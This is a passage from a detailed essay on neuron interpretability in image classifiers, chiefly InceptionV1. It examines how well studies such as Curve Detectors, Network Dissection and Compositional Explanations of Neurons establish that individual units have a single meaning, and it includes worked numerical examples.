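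Superposition should also affect later layers more if rare features are the ones that share units, as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues suggest. The catalogue loosely fits this expectation. Two families cover most of the first layer, while the fifth has over a dozen and still leaves many units that the authors struggled to describe. But later units may be harder to describe simply because they detect more complicated things. The authors leave open whether the later layers can be sorted in the same way.

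Olah's round numbers roughly suggest that the group understood a far smaller share of units outside early vision than the 80 per cent it understood in the first five layers. If about 845 of the 3,000 units that it understood quite well were in early vision, about 2,155 were elsewhere. That is 24 per cent of the remaining units if one uses his total of 10,000, or 45 per cent if one counts only the 4,752 units in the later layers up to mixed5b.

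## Curve detectors: how the best-known clean units were tested

Ten units in mixed3b, the last layer of early vision, are the usual example of units in InceptionV1 with one clear meaning. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, and most strongly to curves at its own orientation. The Circuits researchers expected to understand this family in a week but spent months on it. Their work indicates roughly how much evidence it takes to show that a unit has only one meaning.

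"Curve Detectors" distinguishes several claims that people may be making when they call a unit a curve detector. One is that curves themselves cause the unit to respond, rather than something that often appears with them. Another is that the unit responds to curves in general, whatever their colour, brightness or texture, and over a wide range of radii. The paper also claims that the ten units together cover every orientation, and that they are pure, with "no meaningful secondary function". Purity matters most for the question of how clean the network's units are. It is also the hardest of these claims to establish, because a few drawings are enough to show that curves excite a unit, but no finite set of images can show that nothing unrelated does.

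### Seven kinds of evidence

Olah and colleagues list seven arguments that the units really detect curves.

| Argument | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Optimized images to excite the units | Reliably curves |
| Dataset examples | Looked at photographs that excite the units strongly or moderately | Clear curves at the top, flatter or tilted ones lower down |
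| Synthetic examples | Drew curves of varying orientation and curvature on varying backgrounds | Responses only near the expected orientation, and no strong response to straight lines or sharp corners |
| Joint tuning | Rotated photographs that excite one unit | As that unit stops firing, the unit for the next orientation starts |
| Implementation | Read the incoming weights | A recognizable method of detecting curves, plus many small weights that the researchers could not explain |
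| Use | Followed the outgoing weights | Connections to detectors of circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature |
| Handwritten circuit | Set the weights of a new network by hand | Responses much like those of the original units |

The feature visualizations are strong evidence that the curve detectors are not the kind of mixture seen in 4e:55. The images showed only curves, even when they were optimized to differ from one another. A second stimulus that excited the detectors about as much as curves do would probably have appeared, but one that excited them half as much might not have, because the optimization maximizes the response.

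The incoming weights are useful because they govern the response to every possible image, including images that nobody has tested. Olah and colleagues show the weights from a simpler curve detector in mixed3a to a full one in mixed3b as a five-by-five grid. The large positive weights trace the shape of the curve. At each point along it, the later unit adds up input from earlier units that detect a small piece of curve running in the right direction. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it at every point. The pattern of weights also rotates from one curve detector to the next, which would be very unlikely if the units were not detecting rotated versions of the same feature.

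The small, unexplained weights could still give a unit a second cause of firing. With 256 input units and 25 positions, a mixed3b unit can have 6,400 weights. In an invented example where 100 of these have size 1 and the other 6,300 have size 0.01, the large weights could contribute 100 to the unit's activation and the small ones up to 63. The contributions of small weights normally cancel out, so a second function would require many of them to act in the same direction for the same stimulus. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second function.

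*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the artificial units of the handwritten circuit with the natural units on drawn curves. The artificial units approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations, which is good evidence that the researchers understood how the network detects curves. The result has little bearing on purity, however, because a test containing only curves would not reveal a second function. Running both sets of units on ordinary photographs would be more informative. The artificial units have no second function by design, so the best place to look for one in a natural unit would be photographs that excite it but not its artificial counterpart.

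Olah and colleagues accept that their seven arguments do not fully rule out a second stimulus that makes the units fire, but they conclude that any such stimulus must be rare or produce weaker activations.

### Unit 3b:379 from weak to strong

The researchers looked for weaker responses in one of the ten units, 3b:379. They studied only one because some of the work took a lot of manual labour, but they expected the main results to hold for the others.

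Before ReLU, the unit's weighted sum averages about −200 over the dataset and is positive in only about 11 per cent of cases. The positive activations follow an exponential distribution, so each fixed increase in strength cuts the number of activations by the same factor. If every increase of 100 halved the number, activations above 1,000 would be about a thousand times rarer than activations above zero.

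To see more than these rare extremes, the researchers sampled images at random from every part of the activation range, including the negative values that ReLU sets to zero. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the feature visualization. Weak activations came from curves that were too flat, at the wrong angle or defective in some other way. Most images with activations near zero contained straight lines or no arcs. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the unit's own orientation.

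Many of the images that excited the unit most were of clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To find out what in each image was responsible, the researchers multiplied the activation of every mixed3a unit at every position by its weight into 3b:379. Apart from a constant, these products add up to the unit's weighted sum, so they show how much each input contributed. The researchers then optimized a new picture to excite the mixed3a units in proportion to the absolute values of these products, so that it also included whatever was inhibiting the unit. The new pictures had curves where the photographs did, such as along the rim of a clock.

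One of the researchers also labelled over 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each had activated the unit. The images were chosen at random, with the same number from each activation range of width 100. An image was labelled "curve" if an arc of about the right orientation crossed most of its width, and "imperfect curve" if the arc had at least one significant defect. The other two labels were "opposing curve", for arcs more than 45 degrees off, and "unrelated", for images without a curve.

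The labels separated well by activation, with curves concentrated at the high end. But the unit also fired for many images that the labeller had not classified as curves or imperfect curves, and the optimized pictures showed subtle curves in many of these. After looking at hundreds of arcs, the labeller had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was there. The authors suggest that the unit may be better than a person at finding curves in these cases.

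This explanation may be right, but if every disagreement between the unit and the labeller counts as the labeller's mistake, no photograph can count against the claim that the unit detects curves. The optimized pictures are not fully independent evidence either. Because 3b:379 gets its input mainly from earlier curve and line detectors, a picture made from those inputs will tend to contain curves, even if the photograph has only a texture that weakly excites those detectors. The optimized pictures do show that the photographs act on 3b:379 through its usual inputs. One could test whether the curves are real by painting out each supposed curve and checking whether the activation disappears, or by asking several new people to judge the photographs in small batches.

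### What 55 per cent measures

The labelled sample has equal numbers of images from each bin, which makes strong activations look much more common than they are. To correct for this, the researchers combined the labels with the distribution of activations over the whole dataset. They then measured how much each kind of image contributes to the unit's expected value, which is simply its average activation:

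share due to curves = Σ *a* · *p*(*a*) · *q*(*a*) / Σ *a* · *p*(*a*)

Here *p*(*a*) is the fraction of cases in which the unit has activation *a*, and *q*(*a*) is the fraction of labelled images at that activation that show a curve or an imperfect curve. The result for 3b:379 was 55 per cent.

An invented unit with 10,000 cases shows how the measure works:

| Activation | Cases | Cases labelled as curves | Total activation | Activation due to curves |
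|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,900 | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 800 | 160 | 40,000 | 8,000 |
| 200 | 250 | 150 | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| 600 | 50 | 47 | 30,000 | 28,200 |
| All | 10,000 | 446 | 120,000 | 66,200 |

Curves account for 55 per cent of the unit's total activation (66,200 of 120,000). They make up 94 per cent of the cases in which it fires most strongly, but only 32 per cent of all the cases in which it fires. How often the unit is right therefore depends on which measure is used.

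The top row shows why *Curve Detectors* does not report what fraction of all curves the unit detects. The invented unit fails to fire for 89 images labelled as curves, almost twice as many as appear in its strongest range. But all 89 could be errors if the labeller wrongly saw a curve in one of every hundred images without one. The real data had the same problem, since 3b:379 fired weakly or not at all for most of the images labelled as curves. *Curve Detectors* attributes this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves in photographs.

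Weighting by activation makes sense because a later unit multiplies each activation by a weight, so larger activations have more effect. The authors call the measure conservative. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in a neighbourhood, so weak activations often have no effect.

The other 45 per cent comes from images labelled as having no curve or a curve at the wrong orientation. The paper attributes it to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. Labelling errors could explain a lot of it. In the invented example, the labeller found no curve in 640 of the cases at activation 50 and 100 of those at 200. If half of these had a faint curve, the share due to curves would rise from 55 to 77 per cent. Some of the remainder may come from straight edges and angles. These partly match a curve, as incomplete shapes partly match the line detectors in conv2d2, so a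 response to them does not show that the unit has a second meaning.

Some of the 45 per cent could also come from a real second function. In that case, the images labelled "unrelated" should have something in common, such as fur or lettering, and should still excite the unit after every arc is removed from them. Random misfires would have no common theme. The sample was big enough to reveal a common second stimulus but could easily have missed a rare one. For example, if a bin contained 50 images and a second stimulus caused 2 per cent of the activations in that range, the sample would miss it entirely about 36 per cent of the time. The paper claims only that a second function would have to be rare, and the sample supports that better than it supports the claim that there is none.

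### Drawings of curves and corners

Photographs do not come with measurements of orientation or radius, so the researchers drew their own stimuli, as neuroscientists do when studying the visual cortex. Simple drawings of arcs produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. An arc therefore excites the units very strongly even when it is not part of a clock, cup or wheel. Further drawings confirmed that colour and filled shapes made little difference.

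Tightly curved arcs excited a unit over a wider range of orientations than shallow ones, because a tighter arc of the same length contains more directions and some part of it is more likely to match the unit's preferred orientation. For example, an arc 60 pixels long turns through about 57 degrees if its radius is 60 pixels, but only 14 degrees if its radius is 240.

Barely perceptible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes altered a curve detector's activation by several standard deviations. "Curve Detectors" describes the units as fragile and says that changing individual pixels, rather than just an arc's orientation and curvature, would probably reveal worse failures. Fragility is different from polysemanticity, and Olah and colleagues allow a meaningful feature to be noisy or imperfect. But it means that "responds only to curves" is an approximation, even for these units.

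The researchers also tested whether the units respond to any shape with the right orientation. Straight edges excited them somewhat, since an edge is a curve of infinite radius. Angles excited them most when the two sides came closest to a suitable arc. The peak response grew as the researchers rounded off the corner, which is good evidence that roundness itself matters.

All of these drawings show curves or shapes related to curves, so they would not have revealed an unrelated second stimulus, as in a unit that responds to both cats and cars. The random photographs in the previous experiment are better evidence about purity, despite the problems with the labels.

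The one known oddity in what excites the units is that they respond slightly more when short lines run perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The authors call this combing and suggest several explanations without favouring any. Such lines may be common near important curves, as with the spokes of a wheel or the marks around the rim of a clock. The lines may increase the contrast between the curve and its surroundings, or combing may be a by-product of a convenient way to build a curve detector. Combing might also let the units help to detect fur in some contexts, which would give them a weak second use.

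### Gaps between the ten units

The researchers compared whole families using a radial tuning curve, which plots the response to curves of each orientation around a circle. A unit with one preferred orientation produces a single bulge in that direction.

InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four successive layers, from conv2d2 to mixed4a. In conv2d2 and mixed3a, the plot for a typical unit has a second, weaker bulge on the opposite side of the circle, called an echo. An arch and a bowl both run horizontally at their midpoints, so a detector that relies on short edges can easily confuse them. The ten mixed3b units have no echoes, presumably because detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit them. "Curve Detectors" suggests that the mixed4a curve units are better described as detectors of particular objects, such as the cup-rim unit 4a:406. The mixed3b units are thus the cleanest curve detectors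 in the four layers.

The ten units are spaced unevenly rather than every 36 degrees, and their radial tuning curve has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The authors say one reason for the gaps is that the layer also contains double curve detectors, which respond to curves at two different orientations and help fill in the missing angles. The claim that the family spans all orientations therefore seems to depend partly on units outside the ten.

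It is debatable whether a double curve detector is polysemantic. Both of its stimuli are curves, so by the glossary in *Zoom In* it could count as multifaceted only. The complex Gabor units in conv2d1 also combine opposite cases, but the difference they discard is irrelevant to what they detect. The rest of the curve family keeps different orientations apart, and later layers use that information. A unit that responds to two orientations loses it, and later layers can recover it only by comparing that unit with others. The double curve detector therefore looks more like two features sharing a unit than like one feature that ignores an irrelevant difference.

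The double detectors also show that how pure a family looks can depend on how it is defined. This family includes only the ten units that respond to one orientation each. Adding the units that cover the remaining orientations would make it more complete but less clean. Gorton later used sparse autoencoders to look for curve latents at the missing orientations and to split one double curve detector, 3b:359.

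### The high-low frequency detectors

Curves are an intuitive feature for a vision system to detect, so identifying curve detectors might show only that people can recognize what they already expect. High-low frequency detectors are a useful second case because nobody expected them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* presents them partly as an answer to this concern.

The researchers tested the fifteen units with many of the same methods. Feature visualizations of 3a:136 kept the contrast between fine detail and smoothness even when they were optimized to differ from one another. The photographs that activated it most included a microphone's lattice against a blurred background, a hummingbird's head feathers and the text of a watermark. The unit sometimes fired away from the edges of objects, as long as the fineness of the pattern changed. The researchers also drew patterns with coarse waves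 on one side and fine waves on the other, varying the orientation and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered the full circle.

The weights were simple too. A method that looks for groups of inputs acting together found two in conv2d2, one for fine textures and one for coarse. Fine textures on one side and coarse textures on the other excite each detector, and the opposite arrangement inhibits it. The researchers tested both groups with drawn patterns and found that they responded to fineness and mostly ignored orientation. In the next layer, eight of the 20 units with the strongest connections from these detectors help to detect boundaries.

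This is convincing evidence that the units detect curves, but the evidence that they detect nothing else is weaker than for 3b:379. The article's photographs come from the top of the activation range, and it reports no hand-labelled sample of weaker activations. It relies mainly on feature visualization to rule out other causes.

### From 25 units to the whole network

The ten curve detectors make up 2.1 per cent of the units in mixed3b, while the high-low frequency detectors make up 6 per cent of those in mixed3a. Together, the two families make up 2.4 per cent of the units in early vision and 0.4 per cent of those in all twelve layers.

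The researchers did not pick the ten mixed3b units at random. The units are also not independent cases, because each is roughly a rotated copy of the others. For estimating how common pure units are, they are closer to one success than to ten. Ten randomly picked units that all proved pure would be fairly strong evidence about the layer, even with so small a sample. That result would occur less than 5 per cent of the time if 26 per cent or more of the layer's units were polysemantic.

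Critics have objected to this way of choosing examples since the early months of the Circuits thread. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field relies too much on intuitions about individual examples and that this has sometimes produced "illusory progress". They warn that visual inspection invites cherry-picking and that a single neuron may not represent its network. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, call cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive" in a survey of over 300 works. They accept chosen examples as useful illustrations, but worry that they lead people to overestimate a method and favour methods that work only on simple parts of a network. They want researchers to explain neurons chosen at random, or by someone trying to make the method fail, and to state when a method works only in limited cases.

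Critics have also applied the charge to the Circuits essays. Random visualizations from deep layers of a related network look much less clear than the ones in the essays, and the authors made no statistical allowance for the number of units and connections they could choose from. There are 122,880 pairs of units between mixed3a and mixed3b, so if one pair in 10,000 had orderly-looking weights by luck, there would be about a dozen to find. This concern is reasonable for an isolated circuit but much weaker for the curve detectors, where the same pattern recurs at different orientations and the resulting theory was good enough to build a working copy. Even critics of the wider programme have accepted that the curve study leaves little doubt about how these units work. They still object that detecting curves is a simple task and that months of expert labour per family will not scale to a large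 network.

The Circuits researchers had anticipated some of this. *Zoom In* follows its clean examples with the warning about an "overly rosy picture" and with 4e:55. Their catalogue lets readers inspect the strongest weights of every early-vision unit, partly as a check on cherry-picking. They also explained why they chose curves. Many researchers doubted that meaningful units existed beyond simple edge detectors, and the team hoped to persuade them that at least this one family does. Curves are only a small step beyond edges and are easy to draw, and their detectors are close enough to the input for a researcher to trace every connection.

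Choosing a favourable case is legitimate for that purpose, because one well-tested family refutes the view that no such units exist, however the researchers chose it. The claim is also falsifiable, because the units could have responded to clocks but not to bare arcs, or the handwritten copy could have failed. Olah and colleagues add that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), causal and mechanistic work comes closer than other interpretability research to Leavitt and Morcos's standard, although its hypotheses are still only weakly to moderately falsifiable.

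Leavitt and Morcos regard ablation as a stronger test of curve-selective units. Ablation means switching units off and measuring what the network gets wrong. Without the ten curve detectors, the network should have trouble with round objects. Trouble with something that has no curves would suggest that the detectors have a second function. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the double curve detectors and the earlier curve units might make up for some of the loss.

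The cherry-picking charge is much stronger against the researchers' broader claim that the typical unit is understandable. The curve study supports this claim only indirectly. The researchers say they grasped the basics of the family at first glance, and that months of work confirmed the impression. They take this as a sign that a quick look at visualizations and photographs usually reveals a family's main function. But this is a single confirmation in a family chosen for being easy to study, and the first impression of 4a:406 was wrong. To find out how reliable quick labels are, a study would need to choose units at random, label each after a few minutes, and then test every one the way 3b:379 was tested. Testing even 30 units from mixed3b this way, most of them outside the well-known families, would give better evidence about the layer than further work on curves.

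## Measurements across many units by automatic labels and human observers

Network Dissection, the automatic method that labelled the whisker detector 3b:372 "cat", applies the same rule to every unit in a layer, so nobody chooses the examples. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues used it on several image classifiers, including GoogLeNet, which has the same design as InceptionV1. They trained one GoogLeNet on ImageNet and two on large collections of scene photographs, Places205 and Places365. These networks were trained separately from the one in the Circuits articles, so units with the same number don't correspond.

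### Matching units to outlined regions

The method needs photographs in which people have already outlined and named things. Bau and colleagues merged several such datasets into one, called Broden, with 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to parts, objects and whole scenes. The scoring then has five steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
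2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels above the threshold. These pixels are the unit's mask.
4. For each concept, divide the area that the mask and the labelled region have in common by the area that either of them covers, adding up over the dataset. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.
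5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU as its label, and call the unit a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit's mask covers 1,000 pixels across the whole dataset, aeroplanes cover 2,400, and 400 pixels are in both. Together they cover 1,000 + 2,400 − 400 = 3,000 pixels, so the IoU is 400/3,000, or about 0.13, which is more than three times the cut-off.

The cut-off is low. If the mask and the region are the same size, an IoU of 0.04 requires only about 8 per cent of each to overlap the other. Many units still fail. In one layer listed on a results page from MIT CSAIL, where the group worked, 110 of 384 units pass, covering 40 concepts. About 20 more fall just short, with scores that round to 0.04. Bau and colleagues report that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

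They ranked networks by how many different concepts had at least one detector in the last convolutional layer. GoogLeNet ranked below ResNet and VGG, two later or larger designs, and above AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) added DenseNet, which also ranked above GoogLeNet. Networks trained on scenes had detectors for more concepts than those trained on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains many objects.

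This ranking counts the concepts that a layer covers, whether or not the detectors also respond to other things, so it does not measure purity. Zhou and colleagues also note that the count may favour large networks. The last convolutional layer of their ResNet has 2,048 units, twice as many as mixed5b. GoogLeNet's rank depends on mixed5b, the layer whose visualizations the Circuits researchers found hardest to interpret.

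### What a single label can hide

Let *p* be the share of a unit's mask that lies on the concept, and *r* the share of the concept that the mask covers. The definition of IoU then gives

1/IoU = 1/*p* + 1/*r* − 1

*p* is the important number for judging purity, and the IoU does not determine it. A unit can have a low IoU because it fires mostly for other things, or because it is pure but fires for only some examples of its concept. The invented units below show both cases, with areas in pixels.

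| Unit and concept | Mask | Concept | In both | In either | IoU | Share of mask on concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, aeroplane | 1,000 | 2,400 | 400 | 3,000 | 0.13 | 40% |
| A, dome | 1,000 | 9,000 | 600 | 9,400 | 0.06 | 60% |
| B, train | 1,000 | 7,500 | 1,000 | 7,500 | 0.13 | 100% |

Unit A passes the cut-off for both aeroplanes and domes. The method discards the lower score and records "aeroplane", although domes account for most of the unit's mask. Domes score lower because they cover more of the dataset, which makes the union larger. Unit B is completely pure and gets the same score as A.

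Unit 759 in layer 4e of the GoogLeNet trained on Places365 is a real case rather like A. Bau and colleagues list it on their project page as an aeroplane detector, with an IoU of 0.144. From that score we can conclude only that at least 14 per cent of the mask lies on aeroplanes. In a picture caption in their paper, they describe the same unit as firing for white ellipsoids and jets. Another unit in the layer, 225, fires for horses and dogs.

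The paper calls these units generalizations, which may be right. Horses and dogs are both four-legged animals, and the body of a jet is roughly a white ellipsoid, so unit 759 could be a pure shape detector with a misleading name. The classification depends on whether one describes the objects or their shapes, as with satellite dishes and sombreros in mixed4e. If the label list includes "airplane" but not "white ellipsoid", the unit gets the object label without any test of whether it detects the shape instead.

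Broden's vocabulary is especially limited for early vision. It has only 47 textures and 11 colours, and its makers merged labels that differ only by words such as "left" and "top". Its labels for a family of curve detectors would therefore omit the orientation that distinguishes them. Zhou and colleagues also mention missing concepts, such as the corner of a room, and concepts too specific for the list, such as the leg of a wooden stool.

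Bau and colleagues also had paid raters check the labels of units in an AlexNet trained on scenes. Each rater saw 15 image patches that strongly activated a unit and judged whether a phrase described most of them. Raters confirmed a human-written description for 194 of 256 units (76 per cent) in the last convolutional layer and 57 of 96 (59 per cent) in the first. For those units, they accepted the automatic label 71 per cent of the time in the last layer but 37 per cent in the first.

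The 76 per cent is roughly the share of units with one dominant theme among their strongest responses, not the share of units that are pure. A plainly mixed unit would pass, because "most" of 15 patches can be ten dogs and five cars.

### Rotating a layer's axes

An earlier study of neural networks claimed that almost any weighted combination of units gives a recognizable set of top images, having found no difference between single units and random combinations of them. If this were true, it would matter little that a single unit has a recognizable meaning.

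Bau and colleagues tested the claim by rotating the axes of a layer. For example, take one unit that responds only to cats and another that responds only to cars. Turning the axes by 45 degrees replaces them with

- (cat + car)/√2
- (car − cat)/√2

Both new axes respond to cats and cars, but no information is lost, because the next layer can reverse the rotation. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the 256-dimensional last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, and smaller rotations reduced it less.

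Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 and on ImageNet, and the count fell in both networks. When they retrained the layers above a rotated layer, accuracy rose from 50.3 per cent to 51.7 per cent. The same retraining without the rotation raised it to 51.9 per cent. The later layers could therefore use the rotated axes about as well as the original ones, though the rotated axes made much less sense to people.

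This is good evidence that units are special directions, at least in AlexNet. Neither paper reports the test for GoogLeNet, though nothing suggests that the result would be very different there. But random directions are a weak baseline, because after a random rotation each new axis combines almost all 256 units. Even a unit with two or three unrelated meanings would be much easier to label than such an axis. The experiment shows that units are cleaner than random combinations, but some carefully chosen combinations could still be cleaner than units.

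Bau and colleagues tripled the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 units to 768 and simplified the layers after it. Many more concepts then had a detector, although accuracy hardly changed. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few more detectors. This result fits superposition. If features share units because there are too few units, adding units should let more features have their own, until the useful features run out. But a wider layer also has more units that could pass a low cut-off, and the levelling off may partly reflect the limits of Broden's list of concepts.

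### Logical combinations of concepts

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, addressed the limits of a single label by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT to form longer descriptions. They kept the threshold and the IoU score. Their search starts with single concepts and keeps the ten best. It then tries adding another concept to each, keeps the ten best results, and repeats, up to a limit of ten concepts per formula.

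"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" labelled units with logical formulas that combine several concepts. It tested the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. The average intersection over union (IoU) rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, and longer formulas improved it little. For one unit, the best single label was "bullring". A longer formula that included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields raised the IoU from 0.05 to 0.17. The original label was too narrow, because the unit responds to sports grounds in general.

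Longer formulas also make unrelated meanings visible. Mu and Andreas drew 128 of the 512 units at random, read the formula for each, and judged whether its concepts belonged together. They found that 31 per cent of the units fired for at least some unrelated concepts. The other 88 units were of three kinds:

| Kind | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related in name and appearance | 50 | towers |
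| Related in appearance only | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
| A narrower version of a listed concept | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |

A cradle, a bus and a fire escape have little in common as objects, but Mu and Andreas concluded that the unit detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. The count of polysemantic units depends heavily on how one classifies such cases. Judging by object names alone would add the 28 units in the second row to the 40 that Mu and Andreas called polysemantic, raising the share from 31 to 53 per cent.

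There is independent evidence that units often respond to how things look more than to what they are called. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on scenes. In the last convolutional layer, the labels of 117 of the 256 units changed, in one case from white dogs to waterfalls. For all but eight of these units, what they detected before and after had some similarity in shape, texture, colour or type of object. It therefore seems fair to call the vertical-rail unit pure, provided that someone tests it on rails that are not part of any listed object.

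The 31 per cent figure has other sources of error. With 128 units, chance could move it by about 7 points in either direction. It could be too high because one odd concept in a formula of ten is enough for a unit to count as polysemantic, and a search through 1,105 concepts can find a few that fit by chance. It could also be too low because the method uses only the top 0.5 per cent of activations. A dog detector with a weak car signal, like the ones that *Zoom In* describes in mixed4d, would get a formula about dogs and be counted as pure.

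Even the longer formulas leave most of the units' behaviour unexplained. If the mask and the region were the same size, an IoU of 0.099 would mean they shared only 18 per cent of their area. Mu and Andreas suggest that the rest may be noisy activations, mistakes by the unit, or concepts missing from the list. They also found that the network was somewhat more accurate on images that activated its better-explained units, with a correlation of 0.31. This is weak evidence that better-explained units are more useful to the network.

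### Units described as object detectors

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, questioned whether units that earlier studies had called object detectors deserved the name. They compared several measures of selectivity, mainly on AlexNet, and found that two commonly used measures gave misleadingly high values.

One measure of a unit's selectivity is precision, the share of its most activating images that belong to a single class. Precision ignores all images that activate the unit less strongly. Suppose that ImageNet has 1,200 photographs of one class among 1.2 million, and that a unit fires above some level for 80 per cent of that class and 1 per cent of everything else. It then fires above that level for 960 photographs of the class and nearly 12,000 others. Its top 100 images could still all come from the class, which would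 give it perfect precision.

The other measure is class-conditional mean activation selectivity, or CCMAS, which compares averages:

CCMAS = (*m* − *n*) / (*m* + *n*)

Here *m* is the unit's average activation for its favourite class, and *n* is its average for all other images. A second meaning barely affects the result, because *n* averages it with 998 other classes. Say that a unit averages 10 for one class of cat and 0.5 for every other class. Its CCMAS is 0.905. If it also averages 10 for one class of car, the CCMAS falls only to 0.903, although the unit now responds equally to cats and cars. (The numbers in both examples are invented.)

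Gale and colleagues preferred measures from signal detection, which are based on how often the unit fires when the object is present (the hit rate) and when it is absent (the false-alarm rate). Units that scored high on the older measures often had a low hit rate, a high false-alarm rate, or both. The group then examined units in GoogLeNet and VGG-16 that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors, and found the same problems.

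These results are a strong objection to calling the units "object detectors", but they don't show that the units are polysemantic. A unit that responded only to wheels would miss boats and fire for bicycles, trucks and prams, so it would fail as a detector of any of those classes. Its false alarms would have a common cause, as would those of a unit that detects white ellipsoids. To show that a unit is polysemantic, one has to examine its false alarms and find at least two unrelated causes.

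### Asking people to predict a unit's response

Another way to avoid a fixed vocabulary is to use no labels. If people understand a unit from its pictures, they should be able to say which new images will activate it. *Zoom In* and its companion articles relied on their authors' own understanding, whereas experiments of this kind measured other people's.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) reports an experiment on how well people can predict what activates units in InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images for a unit, either optimized pictures or photographs that strongly activate it, and then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Guessing would be correct in half the trials. Participants chose correctly in 82 ± 4 per cent of trials when the reference images were optimized pictures,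 and more often when they were photographs.

People were also faster and more confident with photographs. The advantage held in most layers, for experts and lay participants, and for visualizations picked by hand or at random. The random picks matter because the visualizations in the Circuits articles were mostly chosen to illustrate a point. The task doesn't test the main advantage of optimized pictures, which is separating causes from things that merely accompany them, so the experiment doesn't show that these pictures are useless. For example, a participant who thinks a snout detector detects dog heads will usually choose the right photograph anyway.

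*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) extended the approach to nine networks and found that larger models and larger datasets did not make units easier to understand. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, then almost a decade old, and the latest ones appeared to be harder. GoogLeNet did well in this study but came near the bottom in Network Dissection. The two results are compatible because Network Dissection measures how many listed concepts a layer covers, while this study measured how well people can predict a unit's response.

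High accuracy on this task is weak evidence that a unit is pure, because both the reference images and the correct answer come from the unit's strongest responses. If a unit responds equally to cats and cars, its reference photographs will probably include both, and a participant who sees a car in one of the new photographs will choose it without needing to find a connection between cars and cats.

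It is easy to work out how forgiving the test could be. Suppose that a unit has *m* unrelated meanings, all equally common among its strongest images, and that participants see *n* of these images as references. Assume also that they choose correctly whenever the meaning in the correct photograph appears among the references, and guess otherwise. The chance that all *n* references miss that meaning is (1 − 1/*m*)ⁿ, and half of the guesses are wrong, so

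accuracy = 1 − ½ · (1 − 1/*m*)ⁿ

| Unrelated meanings | One reference | Four references | Nine references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% | 93% |

With nine references, a unit with five unrelated meanings would score 93 per cent, which is above the 82 per cent that participants reached with optimized pictures. Real participants also make mistakes for other reasons, such as overlooking a texture, and these mistakes could easily lower scores more than mixed meanings do. A pure detector of an unfamiliar texture might score lower than a unit that mixes cats with cars.

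In the 2020 experiment, accuracy with optimized pictures fell to 65 ± 5 per cent when participants saw only one. Mixed units would produce a fall like this, but so would pure units, since one picture rarely shows which of its details matters. Showing fewer pictures is therefore not enough to test purity. To separate the explanations, one could show reference pictures with only one apparent theme and then ask about photographs that activate the unit without fitting that theme.

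The test is even less likely to detect a weak second meaning, such as the car signal in the dog detectors of mixed4d. Cars would appear neither among the references nor among the correct answers, so participants could score 100 per cent without learning that the units also respond to cars. The test would be more informative if it included moderately activating photographs, like those the researchers hand-labelled for 3b:379.

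### How common are polysemantic units?

None of these studies reports what share of InceptionV1's units are polysemantic. The closest figure is Mu and Andreas's 31 per cent for ResNet-18, and a later study shows how much such a figure depends on which activations are included.

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divided each unit's activations into ranges, from weak to strong, and fitted a logical formula to each range. It also reports a manual inspection of 128 random units, which compared the concepts across all the ranges. About 85 per cent of the units fired for some unrelated concepts, and about 15 per cent fired only for related ones.

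| What makes a unit polysemantic | Share of units |
|---|---|
| Unrelated concepts among its strongest activations, allowing for a shared appearance | 31% |
| The same, judging by the names of the objects alone | 53% |
| Unrelated concepts in any range of activations | about 85% |

The middle figure comes from reclassifying Mu and Andreas's 28 units that were related only in appearance. The lowest and highest figures come from different formulas and different labellers, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of weak activations exactly. But the gap is large enough that the choice of range clearly matters.

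The 85 per cent probably overstates how many units have a second meaning in the sense of *Zoom In*. In some activation ranges, the formulas were often just lists of colours, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", and the same few lists recurred for many units. The study calls these ranges unspecialized, meaning that the unit either recognizes nothing specific there or ignores the listed concepts. Zhou and colleagues had seen something similar with Network Dissection. One unit was selective for paintings and another for horses, but at looser thresholds the best label for both was the colour brown.

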